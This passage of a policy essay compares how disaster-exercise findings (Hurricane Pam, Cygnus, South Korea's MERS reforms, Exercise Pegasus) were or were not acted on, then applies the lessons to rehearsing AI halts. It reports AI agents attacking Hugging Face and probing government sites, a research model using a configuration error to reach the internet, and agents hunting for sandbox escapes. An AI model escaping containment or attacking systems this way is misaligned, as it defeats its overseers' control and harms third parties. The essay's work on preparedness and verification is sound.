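In the table, "supports" means that a document or witness shows the explanation at work in that case. This does not prove that the explanation was the main cause. Several explanations may hold for the same gap.

The row on voters records no evidence for or against that explanation, although it has the best statistical support. This counts only slightly against it, because officials rarely write down that a fix would win no votes. Weak follow-up has the most support in the table, but the comparison favors it, because a reader can see that a document lacks a deadline but can't see a motive. It is still the easiest explanation for someone running an exercise to act on, since assigning an owner to a fix takes far less effort than changing how people vote.

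| Explanation | Hurricane Pam | Exercise Cygnus | Crimson Contagion | Event 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reward relief, not preparedness | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Short terms and changes of staff | Supports in part: the state's lead planner left before the work was done | Mixed: a new minister assumed the board was working, but earlier ministers had asked for long-term plans | Silent | Silent |
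| People forget or underrate the danger | Mixed: planners kept asking for money, but FEMA's director became keen only after the 2004 tsunami | Contradicts: the Prime Minister called influenza the greatest risk | Contradicts for HHS, which asked for more than $10 billion; silent on others | Supports weakly: the project's leader had seen leaders lose interest |
| Documents serve to reassure | Mixed: the draft assumed there would be buses, but its authors called it unfinished | Mixed: the report was frank, but the later statement to Parliament was not | Mostly contradicts: officials softened some wording but listed serious failures | Contradicts: the hosts wanted to alarm people |
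| Weak follow-up | Supports: nobody took charge of the buses | Supports: the board stopped meeting with its work unfinished | Supports in part: no deadlines, but only five months to act | Supports: no deadlines or named owners |
| Money and staff had better uses | Supports in part: FEMA cited a lack of money, but compared nothing | Supports in part: officials chose Brexit work, but this doesn't explain the earlier delays | Silent | Silent |

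## Cases in which findings were acted on

The explanations for why gaps stay open all come from failures, so they need checking against cases in which people fixed the gaps. Weak follow-up, for example, is a good explanation only if those people followed up better than the people who left gaps open.

### South Korea after MERS

When MERS reached South Korea in May 2015, the national disease agency (then called the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) at first did every test itself. It added 17 regional government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, but by then the number of new patients was already falling. Hospitals had no officially approved test kit, so they had to use products sold only for research, and officials lost time working out which ones they could trust. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, and the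 agency drew considerable public criticism.

The government then dealt with both causes of the delay. It created an emergency procedure that let laboratories use kits that had not yet gone through normal approval, and the agency set up a standing body in which its staff worked with private laboratory experts. The National Assembly also gave investigators wider powers to trace people through card payments and phone locations.

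Officials first used the emergency procedure in 2016, for the Zika virus, and took about 60 days to approve kits, recruit private laboratories and get them testing. In 2020 they took ten days: the agency invited manufacturers to submit kits on 28 January, the ministry responsible approved the first on 4 February, and 47 medical institutions began testing on 7 February. This is one of the clearest examples of a lesson learned in the strict sense, because the fix worked in two real emergencies.

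### An exercise two weeks before the news from Wuhan

In April 2018 the agency set up a task force for outbreaks of unknown disease. The task force sorted such diseases into five groups by symptoms and worked out which tests would rule out the known causes in each group. On 17 December 2019 it tried this approach in a tabletop exercise with 22 participants, including the head of the agency's laboratory centre. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) described the exercise in *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks*.

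In the scenario, a family of four flies home to Seoul from a tour of China. Three are coughing but none has a fever, so the airport's thermal cameras miss them. By the fourth day the father and grandfather are dead, and on the fifth a nurse, three colleagues and two friends are ill. Laboratory staff rule out Ebola and dozens of other known diseases, grow the virus in cells and sequence it. Twelve days after the samples arrive, they find it is 97.1 per cent identical to a known coronavirus. Experts abroad confirm two days later that the virus is new. The scenario sets this confirmation on 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan's health authority announced the real outbreak.

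Twelve days is slow, and the participants identified a faster option, a pan-coronavirus test, which can detect human and animal coronaviruses, including previously unknown ones. The agency did not have one ready. The exercise therefore produced at least one precise finding, and the people who could act on it were present.

Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, give most of the dates that followed.

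| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2019 | Exercise |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia |
| 3 January 2020 | The task force decides how to test possible cases, and prepares a pan-coronavirus test |
| 7 January | The agency takes samples from its first suspected patient, who turns out not to have the virus |
| 13 January | The WHO shares a test made specifically for the new virus |
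| 20 January | The pan-coronavirus test and sequencing identify South Korea's first case |
| 24 January | All 18 regional laboratories can run the pan-coronavirus test |
| 7 February | The first 47 medical institutions start testing |
| 9 March | 118 institutions can run about 20,000 tests a day |

Press accounts of the South Korean exercise exaggerate slightly. The Reuters article *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (RNZ, 2020) reports that the experts responded to the scenario by developing a method for finding the pathogen, but the task force had been working on that method since 2018. The Japan Times (2022) calls the exercise quarterly, whereas the agency's scientists describe it as the first national training of its kind. Researchers had published a pan-coronavirus test by 2008, so no one had to invent one. The agency wrote its own accounts after its Covid-19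 response had won praise, so hindsight may have made them more favorable.

The exercise seems to have saved about a week, at a guess. According to RNZ, the agency had its method by 4 January, nine days before the WHO shared a specific test. Some of that lead came from reports that Wuhan's outbreak might be a coronavirus, which Kim and colleagues mention alongside the exercise as a reason for preparing the test. The first infected traveller was found on 19 January, so the agency might well have caught her without the exercise. Even so, saving a week would easily justify a day's discussion among 22 people and some three months spent preparing the scenario.

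The capacity to run 20,000 tests a day came from the reforms after MERS. The exercise could not have produced it, because the imaginary outbreak died out after a few cases and nobody had to test a whole city. Britain's scientists also had an effective test by mid-January 2020, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its report on testing and tracing. But the country had no system of widespread testing for several months, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. An early test was of little use without a way to get it into many laboratories quickly.

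The earlier outbreak also explains why the exercise took place. Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led it, told Reuters that the timing was "blind luck", but that the team had formed after the criticism over MERS and that its motto was "never again". South Korea still had a large outbreak in Daegu that February, but the country had recorded only 158 deaths by 30 March.

### Buses for Hurricane Gustav

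New Orleans is a closer comparison because the same city faced the same problem twice. Officials had not found enough bus drivers before Katrina, but they did so in the three years after it.

As Hurricane Gustav approached at the end of August 2008, city buses took people from neighbourhood pick-up points to a central terminal, where coaches and trains carried them to shelters far from the coast. About 18,000 people left New Orleans this way. In all, nearly two million people left southern Louisiana, most by car. Some evacuees complained bitterly about conditions in the shelters, so the plan still had gaps.

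Gustav came ashore south-west of the city on 1 September as a weaker storm than Katrina, and the levees held. The evacuation showed that the buses, drivers and destinations existed this time, but without a flood it could not show how many lives it would have saved in one.

New information accounts for little of the change between 2005 and 2008. The participants in Pam's July 2005 workshop had already written down how many buses and drivers they wanted, and by when. Ray Nagin was the city's mayor throughout. Katrina made it very hard for any official to leave open who was responsible, and it brought federal money and attention. One city and two storms are too few to separate these causes, but together they brought about changes that an accurate warning had not.

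### Britain's new deadlines

Britain is now trying to make follow-up routine, so that it depends less on people remembering the last disaster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* lists ten recommendations from July 2024, two of which deal directly with exercises. One is that the four governments should hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves. The other is that, after any civil emergency exercise, they should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six, setting out each step and which organisation will take it. They may withhold these only for reasons of national security.

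Another recommendation is that each government should tell its legislature, at least every three years, which risks it has identified, which recommendations it has accepted or rejected, and what it would cost to accept the risks compared with reducing them. Ministers who leave a weakness unfixed would then have to explain their reasoning, which hardly anybody did after the four famous exercises.

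The government has adopted some of this. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), last updated on 27 November 2026, links to a public dashboard that tracks progress, so MPs no longer have to rely on a minister's assurance that work is going well. But the dashboard covers only the Inquiry's recommendations, and the findings of an exercise need their own list. A health minister also confirmed in a written answer in December 2025 that the government still puts one department in charge of each type of emergency, a practice the Inquiry wanted to abolish (Parallel Parliament, *Disease Control*, 2025).

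Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first big test of the new approach. The Department of Health and Social Care led it, and every government department, the devolved governments, local resilience forums, businesses and academics took part. On the three core days, participants dealt with a pandemic's emergence (18 September), containment (9 October) and mitigation (30 October). A new enterovirus from a fictional island caused the pandemic, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

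Pegasus improved on Cygnus, which began in week seven and assumed influenza. Players in Pegasus had to consider how to contain a disease and could not rely on the country's stock of influenza drugs. Pegasus may have shared one weakness with the Hurricane Pam exercise, since some plans were still unfinished. NHS England was developing its pandemic response plan as the exercise approached, according to Marsh's board paper *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*.

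### When the Pegasus report is due

Before the exercise, ministers promised in a statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025) to communicate its findings as the Inquiry had recommended. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). Counting from that date, the report was due on 5 February 2026 and the action plan on 5 May.

In December 2025 the health minister said that a single report on all the phases would appear "in due course". The following month a government spokeswoman told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place in the summer and that the report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). As of late November 2026, the full report does not seem to have appeared.

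Ministers could argue that the exercise ends only with the recovery phase. If that phase finished at the end of August, the three-month deadline would fall at the end of November, and a winter report would be slightly late. If the three months started in November 2025, the report is more than nine months overdue. Either way, people who took part in September 2025 have waited longer than the nine months it took to finish the Cygnus report.

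Officials could have published a summary of the first three phases within a few weeks of the Inquiry's deadline instead of waiting for the last phase. They had written interim findings by January 2026, when they were working them into the draft pandemic strategy. A full report on all four phases is of little use to a care-home manager if it arrives a year after the exercise exposed a problem with care homes.

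The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) draws on early findings from Pegasus and came out on 25 March 2026, less than five months after live play ended. It replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which officials were meant to review after Cygnus. The replacement came nine years after that exercise, and only after the COVID-19 pandemic.

The UK government says in *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* that around £1 billion of investment in health protection backs its new strategy. It promises to keep replenishing its stocks of protective equipment, build up its stocks of testing chemicals and equipment, and draft a law for a range of diseases, which would widen the influenza bill that officials wrote after Cygnus. The government introduces its list of measures as "concrete action already taken", but most are in the future tense, such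 as the departmental plans that "will be reviewed" and the bill that "will be drafted". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had criticised this sort of wording in official accounts of the work after Cygnus. Nobody outside government can yet tell which of these promises came from Pegasus, or which Pegasus findings the strategy leaves out.

### Capacity that lapsed

On 19 November 2026 the Inquiry published its seventh report. The report's remit includes how to preserve testing and tracing capacity for future pandemics (Cabinet Office, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026). Baroness Hallett found that Britain had entered the pandemic "woefully ill-prepared" to test and trace nationwide, and that early efforts to contain the virus "were doomed to fail". The larger system that ministers later built was "extremely effective", according to LBC.

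Much of that system no longer exists. The Rosalind Franklin Laboratory in Leamington Spa, the largest of the new testing sites, stopped work in early 2023. The strongest sign that the old services are no longer ready is the government's March 2026 announcement that the UK Health Security Agency will "build a new set of services" for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

Closing a huge laboratory that has nothing to test may be sensible. Between MERS and Covid-19, South Korea kept a legal procedure, a list of people to call and some practice in using both, rather than the capacity to run 20,000 tests a day. These arrangements cost far less than idle machines, and British ministers could have kept similar ones after closing the buildings. In the Inquiry's view, the early response suffered because the government did not know what private and public laboratories could do. Keeping a register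 of them costs very little.

### Publishing the findings

The best argument for publishing exercise reports is that the people who must act on them are often not invited to the exercise. The secrecy around Cygnus kept private care homes from learning that hospitals planned to send them patients. Publication also lets outsiders check official claims. If the 22 lessons from Cygnus had been public in 2017, a journalist could have asked about each of them every year, and the long gap between the board's meetings would have been harder to overlook. Outsiders may also help, as when a private laboratory reads about a shortage of testing capacity and offers its own.

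Officials have decent reasons to be cautious about publishing an exercise's findings, especially when it simulates an attack, since a list of gaps could help a real attacker. Staff may hide mistakes if they expect newspapers to report them. Hospitals and suppliers may refuse to share commercial information. People can also take a published scenario as proof of a plot, as the organisers of Event 201 found.

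Secrecy doesn't reliably protect candour, though the fear of losing it is reasonable. HHS officials softened the wording of the Crimson Contagion report even though few people would be allowed to read it. The security argument is strong for details such as the location of a vaccine store. It is usually weak for a natural outbreak, because a virus can't exploit published information, though a hostile government might still learn something about a country's general weaknesses. British officials nevertheless cited national security when they refused to release details of Exercise Alice. Under the Inquiry's wording, they could try this again unless someone independent has to agree.

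South Korea's exercise complicates the case for publishing findings. Reuters described a document in March 2020 that was still not public, and the agency's scientists did not submit their account to a journal until that June. The secrecy did no obvious harm, because the agency that found the gap could close it itself. Publication matters most when people in other organisations have to fix the problem.

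A workable compromise would be to give the full report to everyone with a task in it, publish a version without the dangerous details, and always publish the action plan. An entry such as "The health department will agree a plan with care-home providers by March" gives an attacker nothing useful.

### What the fixes had in common

| Fix | Recent disaster | Who had to act | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
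| South Korea's emergency approval of test kits | MERS, 2015 | Government agencies and private laboratories | Zika in 2016, Covid-19 in 2020 |
| South Korea's pan-coronavirus test | MERS, 2015 | The disease agency alone | Covid-19, within weeks |
| Assisted evacuation of New Orleans | Katrina, 2005 | City, state and federal governments | Gustav in 2008 |
| Britain's draft pandemic bill | None as severe | Two departments, with help from others | Covid-19 |
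| Evacuation guide for Plaquemines Parish | None as severe | The parish | Katrina, a month later |

The first three fixes followed a disaster that had embarrassed the people responsible. The last two did not, so an exercise has sometimes been enough. In both of those cases, though, a few officials could make the fix on paper, at low cost and without bargaining with anybody who might refuse. Among the cases here, no exercise alone produced an expensive fix that several organisations had to share. The American purchase of smallpox vaccine followed both Dark Winter and the real attacks of autumn 2001, so it cannot be credited to the exercise alone. There may be better examples that nobody has written up, since a gap that is closed quietly attracts little attention.

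These cases fit some explanations for failure better than others. Every case in the table had a clear owner, which supports the importance of follow-up. But the buses also had obvious owners before Katrina, who settled the matter among themselves only after the storm. This suggests that a named owner is enough for small fixes, while large ones also need some pressure on the owner.

A disaster doesn't guarantee pressure to act. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed roughly 12,000 Americans, but the government never fully replaced the masks it had used. South Korea changed its whole testing system in response to MERS, which killed 38 people there. Whether the public blames somebody seems to matter more than the number of deaths, although two examples are weak evidence.

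Any pressure to act that a disaster creates probably doesn't last. New Orleans had its evacuation buses within three years of Katrina, and South Korea first used its emergency approvals within about a year of MERS. The British strategy's target date for improving preparedness in England is 2030, ten years after Covid-19 arrived.

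## Acting on what a rehearsal of an AI halt finds

Researchers and governments have been holding AI crisis exercises since at least 2024. The published ones were mostly discussions, so they show little about whether anyone could turn off a system that others rely on. Better evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work and described what they had fixed. OpenAI made one set of repairs in 11 days, but it was the main judge of whether they worked.

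### What the AI exercises found

The exercise that came closest to rehearsing an AI halt was Robot Insurgency, which RAND, an American research institute, ran four times from spring 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe a two-hour tabletop exercise in which the players advise the American president. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and that nobody controls them.

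All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected but doubted that the United States could do so on a wide scale. The players didn't know which machines were most at risk, and pointed out that many robots might have come from foreign companies. They wanted manual backups, a plan written before the crisis, and a way to shut down selected systems with the makers' help. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines.

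These findings have the same weakness as the recommendations of Event 201. RAND cannot assign work to a government department or a robot manufacturer, and Smith and colleagues describe the missing capabilities as ones that "the U.S. government or other actors could pursue". Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts, who could write about the problem but could not fix it themselves.

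RAND Europe ran a different scenario with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The players' government had funded FlowGPT, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and harming a company the government had backed.

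Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Ministers lost most of their leverage, because an order to the developer would not stop people from running their copies. Players in all three countries also spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, and wanted to agree on thresholds for that beforehand.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held an exercise in June 2024 with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. CISA describes it as a simulated cyber incident in an AI-enabled system and does not mention a halt. The main benefit was modest. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the agency learned whom to call at the companies, and vice versa. But CISA was already writing a playbook for such incidents, so it was responsible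 for the lessons and had a document to put them in. It published the playbook in January 2025.

Other exercises have covered related problems. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes an event with Fairfax County, Virginia, on how AI could disrupt emergency services, from slow responses to long shutdowns. Those disruptions are closer to what a hospital would face in a halt, although the exercise dealt with disruption caused by AI rather than by losing access to it.

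Exercises already produce plenty of discussion. Girven, one of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. It is harder to turn that discussion into tasks for specific people. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers foster "robust safety cultures", which is as hard to check as anything Public Health England wrote after Cygnus.

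### Two developers stop some of their own work

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first paused after its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

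Less than a month later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The second incident may have involved a different weakness from the first, but it still shows that the summer's repairs had not made the company's systems secure and that OpenAI had judged itself ready too soon.

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then patched software, tightened restrictions on its networks, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed training on 1 October, having found the problems and funded and completed the repairs within 11 days. After Cygnus, the British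 government took years to do the same kind of work, and some of it was never done. OpenAI could move so quickly because it needed no one else's money or permission.

OpenAI also decided by itself when the work was good enough. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders could hardly test that, because they learned of the pause on 25 September, about five days after it began by OpenAI's count, and OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

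Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By the strict definition, these weaknesses are still lessons identified, though OpenAI may well have fixed them properly.

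One of the flaws from the September pause was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Someone had corrected the error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version came out, so for months hardly anyone had the fix. Brotli's maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the flaw.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In September its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. The company then delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,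 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists what Anthropic is doing during the pause. The company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 other employees. It trains sensitive models on isolated computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

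In techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger asks how outsiders could confirm Anthropic's delay when they never saw the original date and won't see the day pretraining starts. He still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic told investors about one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The number of vulnerabilities fixed is harder to interpret, since 18,000 trivial repairs could still leave one serious hole.

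Anthropic is better placed to get an independent check than OpenAI was in September. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic agreed in October to let METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably confirm the dates in an afternoon and assess the quality of the repairs in a few weeks.

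All of these pauses were voluntary and covered training and internal use. Anthropic released new models while it prepared for the delay, so its customers did not have to manage without AI. The pauses show that a developer can stop some of its own work when it wants to, but not that it could comply with a sudden government order. They also provide almost no evidence about how a hospital that uses its products would manage without them.

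### How far the comparison with disasters holds

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on pandemic planning and counter-terrorism to examine what the American government could do about sudden AI threats. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China could build on its general emergency system, which has had a single framework since the early 2000s. Both have a good case for borrowing existing emergency methods and systems, but the reasons that exercise findings go unfixed don't all apply equally to an AI halt.

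In both fields, the burden of preparing is immediate. It may be heavier in AI, because a company that prepares can lose ground to its rivals, while a region that buys spare ventilators doesn't lose patients to the region next door. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals hold themselves to comparable standards. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

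As with the buses in New Orleans, responsibility for arranging a fallback is also divided in an AI halt, at least for anyone who uses AI. A hospital buys software from one company, which may run it on another company's model in a third company's data centre, and a regulator may order the halt. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to arrange the fallback.

Halts are rare for organizations that use AI, but less rare for developers. A hospital may never experience an ordered halt, so its managers will always find something more urgent to pay for. OpenAI, however, paused twice in three months and expects to "hit pause" again. Such pauses give developers practice that hurricane planners don't get, but customers get none because the services they use keep running.

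The comparison is weakest on time, because findings about AI go out of date faster. New Orleans was still below sea level after the Hurricane Pam exercise. RAND's players imagined a crisis in late 2025 or early 2026, which has already passed, and any list of vulnerable machines they had drawn up would now be badly out of date. A successful retest of an AI system may be of little use six months later if the developer has replaced the model, so someone has to repeat the test after each big change rather than every three years.

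FEMA did not make hurricanes, whereas an AI developer makes the hazard and usually controls the switch. This is why OpenAI could finish its repairs so fast. It also means that one company judges how serious the danger is, pays for the delay, and decides whether the repairs are adequate. The European officials disliked having to rely on the developer's own risk assessment, and wanted independent experts. Outside verification therefore matters more after an AI rehearsal than after most disaster exercises. (With an open-weight model, the developer loses control of the switch on the day of release.)

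### A hospital group with no rota

An invented case shows how growing reliance on AI affects a fix for a problem found in a rehearsal. A group of eight American hospitals uses an AI service to assign nurses to shifts and patients to operating rooms, and the service makes 1,000 such decisions a day. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator announces that a regulator has ordered the developer to stop running the model behind the service for ten days. A manager says that staff would go back to making the assignments by hand, and the facilitator asks who would do it. Nobody has drawn up a schedule by hand for two years, and only the service has a current list of which nurses are qualified for intensive care.

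The finding should go to the chief operating officer, who can order nurse managers to attend training. The head of IT is the more obvious owner and can restore a computer, but doesn't have that authority.

As a cheap alternative, her supplier offers to switch the service to another developer's model. She should accept, because the switch would work if the halt applied to only one company. But it would fail if the order covered every model above a certain size, so the hospitals still need people who can do the work.

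One trained person can make 50 decisions a day, so the group needs 20 trained people. Training costs $2,000 each, or $40,000 in all. Four practice days a year, at $400 a person per day, add $32,000 annually. These sums are small for eight hospitals, and the main constraint is staff time. The group can release only ten people a year from their other duties, so training all 20 will take two years.

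She shouldn't wait that long to act. Within 30 days, the group can start saving a copy of the rota and the staff list every night on a computer that works without the service. This would cost a few thousand dollars at most and get the hospitals through the first days of a halt, because the rota for those days would already exist.

For the retest, she has the service turned off at one hospital for eight hours on an ordinary weekday, without warning the schedulers. The supplier stands by to restore it if a patient is at risk. The hospital passes if the staff fill 95 per cent of the next day's shifts by 4 p.m.

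Now suppose the hospitals like the service and their use of it doubles every year, while the training goes exactly to plan.

| Time since the exercise | Decisions the service makes each day | Decisions trained staff could make | Decisions with no fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 6 months | 1,410 | 250 | 1,160 |
| 1 year | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 18 months | 2,830 | 750 | 2,080 |
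| 2 years | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The chief operating officer has finished on time and within budget, but the gap is three times as large as when she started. In general, if reliance doubles every year, a fix sized for today's need that takes *T* years to complete will cover 2⁻ᵀ of the need when it is ready. That is 25 per cent after two years, 71 per cent after six months and 94 per cent after one month. Speed matters more here than it did for ventilators, because a region's need for ventilators doesn't double during contract negotiations.

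She could plan for 4,000 decisions instead, but that takes 80 trained people, and training ten a year would take eight years. Or she could stop the hospitals from finding new uses for the service until the fallback catches up. This works, but the hospitals would forgo whatever the new uses would have saved.

It is probably better to identify which decisions can't wait. If 15 per cent are urgent, such as staffing intensive care, the service makes 150 urgent decisions a day now and will make 600 a day in two years. The trained staff could handle all of these from about the fifth month, but would fall behind again about nine months after the training ended, which gives her a date for reviewing the plan.

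The assumed yearly doubling can't continue for long, because hospitals have only so many shifts to fill. If the total is 2,500 decisions a day, the gap stops growing at that number, and the finished fix covers 40 per cent of it. But counting decisions may understate the problem, because the longer a service does the work, the fewer employees remember how they used to do it.

### Rules for following up

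The costs in the table are rough guesses for an organisation of about this size.

| Rule | Case behind it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set money aside for fixes before the rehearsal | Hurricane Pam, where a follow-up session fell through for lack of travel money | Perhaps as much again as the rehearsal |
| Give every finding an owner and a deadline before people go home | Crimson Contagion, whose recommendations had no deadlines | An extra hour, with somebody senior in the room |
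| Make a small fix within a month, even if the full one takes years | South Korea's disease agency, which had a way of testing for unknown coronaviruses within three weeks of its exercise | A few days of staff time |
| Tell everyone who has to act, including those who weren't invited | Exercise Cygnus, whose findings did not reach private care homes | A higher risk of leaks |
| Retest without notice, and again after every big change | Chicago's live test of handing out medicines | A disrupted day each time |
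| Have an outsider verify the fix | OpenAI's repairs, which METR and Redwood had not verified | Evaluators' pay, and perhaps a longer pause |
| Write down each refusal, with a reason and a date for reconsidering it | Britain's decision to pause pandemic planning for Brexit | An hour's work, and possibly embarrassment later |
| Limit new uses of AI until the fallback works | None among the disasters; it rests on the hospital arithmetic | Delayed savings |

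Most of these cost little, so an organisation can't claim it skipped them for lack of money. Developers have most reason to resist the rule on outside verification. If an evaluator had needed one more week to check OpenAI's September repairs, the pause would have lasted 18 days instead of 11. A fair compromise might be to let the developer restart when it thinks it is ready, provided that an outsider checks the repairs within 30 days and publishes the result. The developer would still risk having to stop again.

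Before it stops anything, a developer should also write down what would justify a restart. Unlike OpenAI's confidence, a condition such as "no agent gets out during five days of testing by an outside team" is something others could check, and engineers under pressure to resume would find it harder to interpret loosely.

Assigning an owner and a deadline will probably be enough to get the rota copied every night, but it was not enough for the big, shared fixes after the disaster exercises. Those were made only when a recent embarrassment put pressure on the owners. Anthropic's delay is a partial exception. The company says the delay was expensive and that no incident at Anthropic caused it, but it followed a summer in which AI agents were in the news for attacking other people's computers. If that pressure fades, as it did after other disasters, the law will matter more.

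### Who could enforce a fix

Hospitals have the clearest existing duty to act on exercise results. Those that treat patients under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, must test their emergency plans twice a year, document the results and revise the plans as needed, or they can lose their Medicare payments. The rule doesn't mention AI, and "as needed" leaves a lot to the hospital's judgement, but an inspector could ask the invented group what it had done about its missing rota.

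California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require them to rehearse a halt, but a developer that promised in its framework to hold a shutdown drill every six months, and to fix what it found within 90 days, would be legally bound to keep that promise. It could change the framework later, but it would have to publish its reasons. This seems the easiest way to make a promise about follow-up enforceable, and a developer could use it now.

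Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk from one of the most capable models, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission could use this power to get a developer to fix a problem found in a rehearsal, but only after establishing that the risk is serious. The power was not designed for routine findings from exercises.

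Contracts may do more than any of these for ordinary users. The hospitals could refuse to renew their contract for the scheduling service unless the supplier promises notice of any halt, a nightly copy of the data and help with one live test a year. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers.

Most of the rest is voluntary. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it can't compel anyone. Neither can the new hotline on which the United States and China are to report AI incidents to each other. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but this is an experiment it can end at any time. It wants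 Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Giving evaluators a legal right to enter would solve much of the verification problem. But all five of the proposal's principles concern developers, and none appears to require the hospital to find out who can draw up a rota.

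### Objections

Some people think a halt is the wrong response. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, since he thinks making very advanced AI safe will take many years.

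A rehearsal can't settle that argument, which is about long halts across whole countries. But Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so the company should know whether it is able to stop.

A halt could also be a mistake in a particular crisis. RAND's players wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack but cooperate with it if a rogue AI had. They couldn't do both, so they looked for "no-regret" measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible. The hospital's manual rota is one such measure, because it would also help after a cyberattack or if the supplier went bankrupt. It makes sense to put these measures in place first. The organisers should also let players decide against a halt, or the exercise will only confirm what the organisers already believed.

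A more worrying objection is that good preparation makes a halt too easy to order. Suppose an unprepared halt costs a country $1 billion, preparation cuts that to $200 million, and officials then order three needless halts a decade instead of one. The cost per decade still falls from $1 billion to $600 million, and preparation loses money only if officials order more than five needless halts in that time. These invented figures leave out deliberate abuse. A government that could halt AI easily might do so to punish a company it disliked, or to cut off services that its critics rely on.

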